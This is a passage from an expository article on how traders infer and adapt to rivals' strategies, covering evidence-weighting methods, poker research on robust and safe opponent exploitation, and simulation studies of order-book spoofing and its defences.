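|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 27% | 68% | 72% |
| 250 days | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 days | 0.6% | 50% | 50% |

A window as long as the spells of dominance is right only half the time, because data from the previous spell outweighs newer data for the first half of each spell. With a push of 0.3% and a cost of 0.1%, someone who trades every day has to be right two days in three to break even. If each spell lasts a year, the best window, about 80 days, is right 68% of the time and earns almost nothing. Trading only when the window strongly favours one group would do somewhat better.

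Discounting shrinks old evidence gradually instead of dropping it all at once. Each day, the trader multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number slightly below 1 and then adds the new evidence. With a factor of 0.99, evidence loses half its weight in 69 days. This also limits confidence: even if trend followers dominate for decades, average evidence takes the estimate no higher than 0.78. When contrarians take over, the trader stops buying after about 26 days but needs about 147 days to start trading the other way. With a factor of 0.98, the ceiling is 0.65, which is below the trading threshold, so the trader would trade only after a lucky streak of evidence.

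A hidden-regime model treats the dominant group as a hidden state that can switch on any day with some probability $h$. The trader allows for a switch before each day's return,

$$P_T' = (1-h)\,P_T + h\,(1-P_T)$$

and then updates the odds as usual. If spells last 250 days on average, $h$ is 0.004, and an estimate of 0.95 drops to 0.946 overnight. An average day's evidence adds back only 0.0006, so the estimate cannot stay that high, and average evidence holds it near 0.78. Spells have to last roughly 120 days on average before average evidence takes the estimate to 0.667. Using the size of moves as well would cut this to about 75 days. Streaks of unusually strong evidence will still carry the estimate past the threshold in faster-changing markets, and if the model is right, trading then makes sense.

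The method's drawback is that the trader has to specify in advance what the regimes are and how often they switch. If each spell lasts 250 days, twenty years of prices contain about twenty switches, none of them labelled. If a new kind of trader arrives who fits neither regime, the model will still assign those days to one of the two.

A change-point test keeps the old estimate until the evidence against it is strong. A common version adds up the daily evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A low limit catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms, each of which makes the trader throw away good data. If the trader accepts one false alarm a year on average, the test takes about 75 days to detect that contrarians have replaced trend followers. With one false alarm every four years it takes about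 150 days, and with one every ten years about 200.

Each day's price carries little information, and none of the four methods gets around that. Aldridge's lower bound on the number of observations applies to any method in a market that never changes, and a changing market is harder. A trader who wants to adapt faster needs better evidence each day, for example from orders, news or many assets at once.

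### What happens when trading programs retrain

A learning program forgets in much the same way when its owner retrains it on recent data. Shimao tested repeated retraining in a simulated market of neural networks. Several of the fitted coefficients settled down when every round reused the same random market disturbances, but they kept drifting when each round used fresh data. Since the only difference was the sample, the drift probably came from noise in each new batch. A firm that retrains on short recent samples will therefore sometimes change its trading in response to noise, and rivals estimating the mix will see a real change.

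Retraining also did not protect the advantage of better forecasting. After six rounds of retraining, an investor's benefit from upgrading to a larger network still fell as more rivals adopted one, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units of money, a drop of 44%. Prices already reflected much of what the larger networks had worked out. These figures average only three training runs, but they suggest that an estimate can lose much of its value because other traders have made the same one, even if it is still correct.

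Whether fast adaptation helps depends on how much a trader can learn from each observation. Gemini-3-Flash could work out its rivals' behaviour within 50 periods because prices in that game followed directly from the participants' forecasts. Real prices are much noisier, and Lou and Polk used rolling windows of 10 or 20 years to measure crowding, even though their measure draws on hundreds of shares at once.

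### When the model of the rival is wrong

An out-of-date estimate is one kind of wrong model, and poker researchers have measured the losses that wrong models cause. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modeled seven programs that play two-player limit Texas Hold'em, typically after watching each one play 5 million hands. They computed the strategy that wins most against each model, called a best response, and played it against all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium.

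The best responses beat the programs they targeted but lost to many of the others. Two of the programs used the same method and differed only in how long their computation had run. Even so, the best response to one won 30% less against the other than the best response to that other program did. If a trading firm retunes its program slightly, traders who modelled the old version could lose a similar share of their profits.

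Johanson and colleagues proposed a hedge, the restricted Nash response. It takes three steps.

1. Choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the model.
2. Assume that the rival follows the model on a fraction $p$ of hands and plays however it likes on the rest.
3. Compute an equilibrium of this altered game, and play one's own side of it.

This is a best response when $p=1$ and ordinary equilibrium play when $p=0$. They proved that for any $p$ above 0, no strategy with the same limit on worst-case losses does better against the model. Their tests used a $p$ for which the worst-case loss was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows winnings in those units. A player who always folds loses 750.

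| Program modelled | Best response against it | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average over all eight | Near-equilibrium play against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

Hedging gives up much of the profit from very weak players and almost none of the profit from strong ones, and it turns large average losses into gains. Near-equilibrium play, which doesn't model opponents, averaged 56, and only four of the seven restricted responses beat it. Even a hedged model earns little when it describes the wrong rival. The response built for A60 averaged 78, but almost all of that came from playing A60. Against the other seven programs it averaged about 7, while near-equilibrium play averaged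 51.

Johanson and colleagues also tested a program that switched among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands, according to which had been winning. It played two programs that it had no model of. It beat them by more than near-equilibrium play did when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did badly when they were best responses. This is some evidence that a small set of hedged strategies can cope with unfamiliar opponents.

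The same hedge works for the one-day trade. Suppose the trader trusts the model with probability $p$, and otherwise assumes that the crowd pushes the price against the trade by the full $\beta$. After a rise, buying is worthwhile if

$$\beta\,\big[\,p\,(P_T-P_C)-(1-p)\,\big] > c$$

With $P_T=0.8$, $P_C=0.2$, a push of 0.3% and a cost of 0.1%, the trader should buy only if $p$ is above 0.83. Without the hedge, the threshold is lower, and an estimate of 0.83 would clear it easily. The formula assumes that the unmodelled part of the market can push the price no harder than the modelled crowd, which would not hold in a crash.

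### Risking only what a rival has given away

A restricted response can still lose to a rival who changes strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* whether a player can exploit mistakes without ever risking more than equilibrium play would. Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the rule in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The player keeps a running total of "gifts", the amounts the rival has given away by playing worse than a best reply to the player's equilibrium strategy. The player may use an exploiting strategy only if its worst-case loss is no larger than that total.

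Rock-paper-scissors shows when a player can safely exploit a rival. If the player chooses each move a third of the time, all of the rival's replies do equally well, so the rival never gives away any points. Even after seeing rock five times in a row, the player cannot safely exploit the pattern. Suppose the game has a fourth move, "pass", which loses one point to each of the other three. If the rival passes once, the player's total rises to one. A player who expects rock can then play paper, because the most it can lose is that one point, to scissors. If the rival does play rock, the total rises to two, and if it plays scissors, the total returns to zero and the player goes back to equilibrium play.

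The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. Their version guarantees only that exploiting will not make the player's worst case worse, and it improved results in their tests on simplified forms of poker. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also relaxes the older standard of safety, because any strategy a computer can find in a complex game is probably somewhat exploitable already.

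*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that limits a player's losses from a guarantee that the player learns how an opponent plays. If a player uses only strategies whose worst-case loss stays within a chosen limit, that limit holds even when opponents adapt, and the player needs no model of them. But learning how an opponent plays from many hands requires the opponent's strategy to stay the same.

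Guo also shows that more data can make a wrong model look more certain. In poker, a player who folds never shows their cards, so two opponents who fold equally often, one with weak hands and one with strong hands, can look identical until hands reach a showdown. An estimate based only on the hands that players show converges to the wrong answer while its error bars shrink. Guo's remedy is to use some of the allowed loss to steer hands to a showdown. With a million hands, this raised the method's guaranteed gain by 43% against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round.

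Market data has similar gaps, because a trader who decides not to trade leaves no order. In quiet years, the data may show no trace of funds' risk limits or of the capital of value investors who are waiting for a wide gap between price and value. A small test trade could serve the same purpose as Guo's probe, but it would reveal only how traders respond to small moves.

### Why not trading is the safe baseline

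Equilibrium play is a safe fallback in poker only because there are two players whose gains and losses cancel out. In a game with many players, Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium*, a player who follows an equilibrium may earn very little if the others are irrational or follow a different equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini add that nobody has settled which strategy is optimal even in very small games with several players. A market has thousands of players, so traders can't compute an equilibrium strategy to fall back on when their model of the other traders fails.

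A trader can plan for the worst case by assuming that all the others cooperate to hurt it, even at their own expense. This is so cautious that the resulting plan is never to trade, since a trader who stays out loses nothing to the others. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini offer a middle course for two-player games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Their method lets a player separately set its confidence in a prediction and the amount it is willing to lose if the prediction is wrong.

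A trader can adopt the same two settings, with not trading as the baseline. Suppose someone with \$100,000 is willing to lose \$2,000 on the estimate. A share can fall to zero, so to guarantee that limit they can hold only \$2,000 of shares, with no borrowing or short selling. If they assume that the share cannot fall by more than 20% before they can sell, they can hold \$10,000, but a larger fall would lose them more than \$2,000. At 0.2% per trade, the \$10,000 position earns \$20 a day on average when the estimate is right, and typically gains or loses about \$300 from news.

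Adding past profits to the \$2,000 resembles the gift rule but lacks its justification. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule compares a rival's moves with the best ones available, so a run of good cards does not count as a gift. A trader's profits mix other people's mistakes with luck, so someone who raises their stake after each win will often be betting more because of luck. The detection-time formula gives the time needed to separate the two.

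### False orders

Some rivals also plant false evidence. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade, so that other traders see more buying or selling interest than there is. US law has banned it since 2010. In 2015 the Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, alleging that he used an algorithm to place about \$200 million of such orders before the Flash Crash of May 2010 and replaced or modified them 19,000 times. Later research has questioned whether he did much to cause the crash.

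*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates markets in which some traders learn from the order book and others ignore it. The learners use recent orders and trades to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, and choose the price with the highest expected gain. The others set prices from their own estimate of value, with a random margin. All the traders receive noisy information about value.

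The spoofer keeps a false buy order for 200 units just below the best real one. Real buy orders total about 12 units in the markets with 28 traders and 30 in the markets with 65. The false order raises the learners' estimates of the asset's value, so they raise their prices. Wang and colleagues ran each market with and without the spoofer, keeping everything else the same, and compared total gains from trade in the model's units.

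| Effect of spoofing | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who learn from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignore the book | +19 | +40 |
| Profit of a trader who buys, spoofs and sells | from 201.8 to 206.1 | from 46.3 to 50.5 |

The learners' losses were about 1% of the greatest possible total gain from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one. The spoofer gained less than the learners lost, although its extra profit was statistically significant. Learners also misled one another. In markets where they outnumbered the other traders, the price rise tended to grow over time, as each learner's higher orders seemed to confirm what the rest believed. Where most traders ignored the book, their orders partly corrected the price. The price rise faded towards the end of trading, when everyone had gathered more evidence about value.

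Wang and colleagues then let traders change strategy in response to the spoofer. In most settings fewer of them learned from the order book, but some still did, because they usually gained more from genuine orders than they lost to false ones. Total gains were higher in markets where some traders learned from the book, even with a spoofer present. The order book is therefore still worth using when some orders are false, but a trader should trust it less in thinly traded assets.

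Other simulations also find that spoofing can hurt traders who rely on the order book. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders lost money to a spoofer, and lost more as the false orders grew, up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing is much less profitable, and does less harm to others, in markets with many waiting orders. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) shows that learning algorithms can learn to manipulate the order book without anyone intending it, and considers conditions on the Nasdaq exchange that favour this.

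False orders are hard to spot one by one because traders routinely cancel orders. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, half of them within a second. They propose that exchanges hide the best few price levels in the book, so that a spoofer can't see the real orders that would keep the false ones from trading. Hiding one or two levels greatly reduced the price distortion, and most learners could still use the book, but hiding four could drive many of them away from it. Wang and colleagues also tested learners who ignore the price levels where false orders are most likely.

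A trader who infers the strategy mix can use the same idea and give more weight to evidence that is expensive to fake. A spoofer pays almost nothing for an order that never trades, but faking trend followers in the price record requires real trades. If \$10 million of net orders moves a share's price by 0.3%, a rival imitating the trend-following crowd in the running example would have to trade \$10 million every day in the direction of the last move. At half the round-trip cost per trade, that comes to about \$5,000 a day, or \$300,000 over 60 days, plus the risk of the positions. This would raise a sign-counting trader's estimate only to 0.68.
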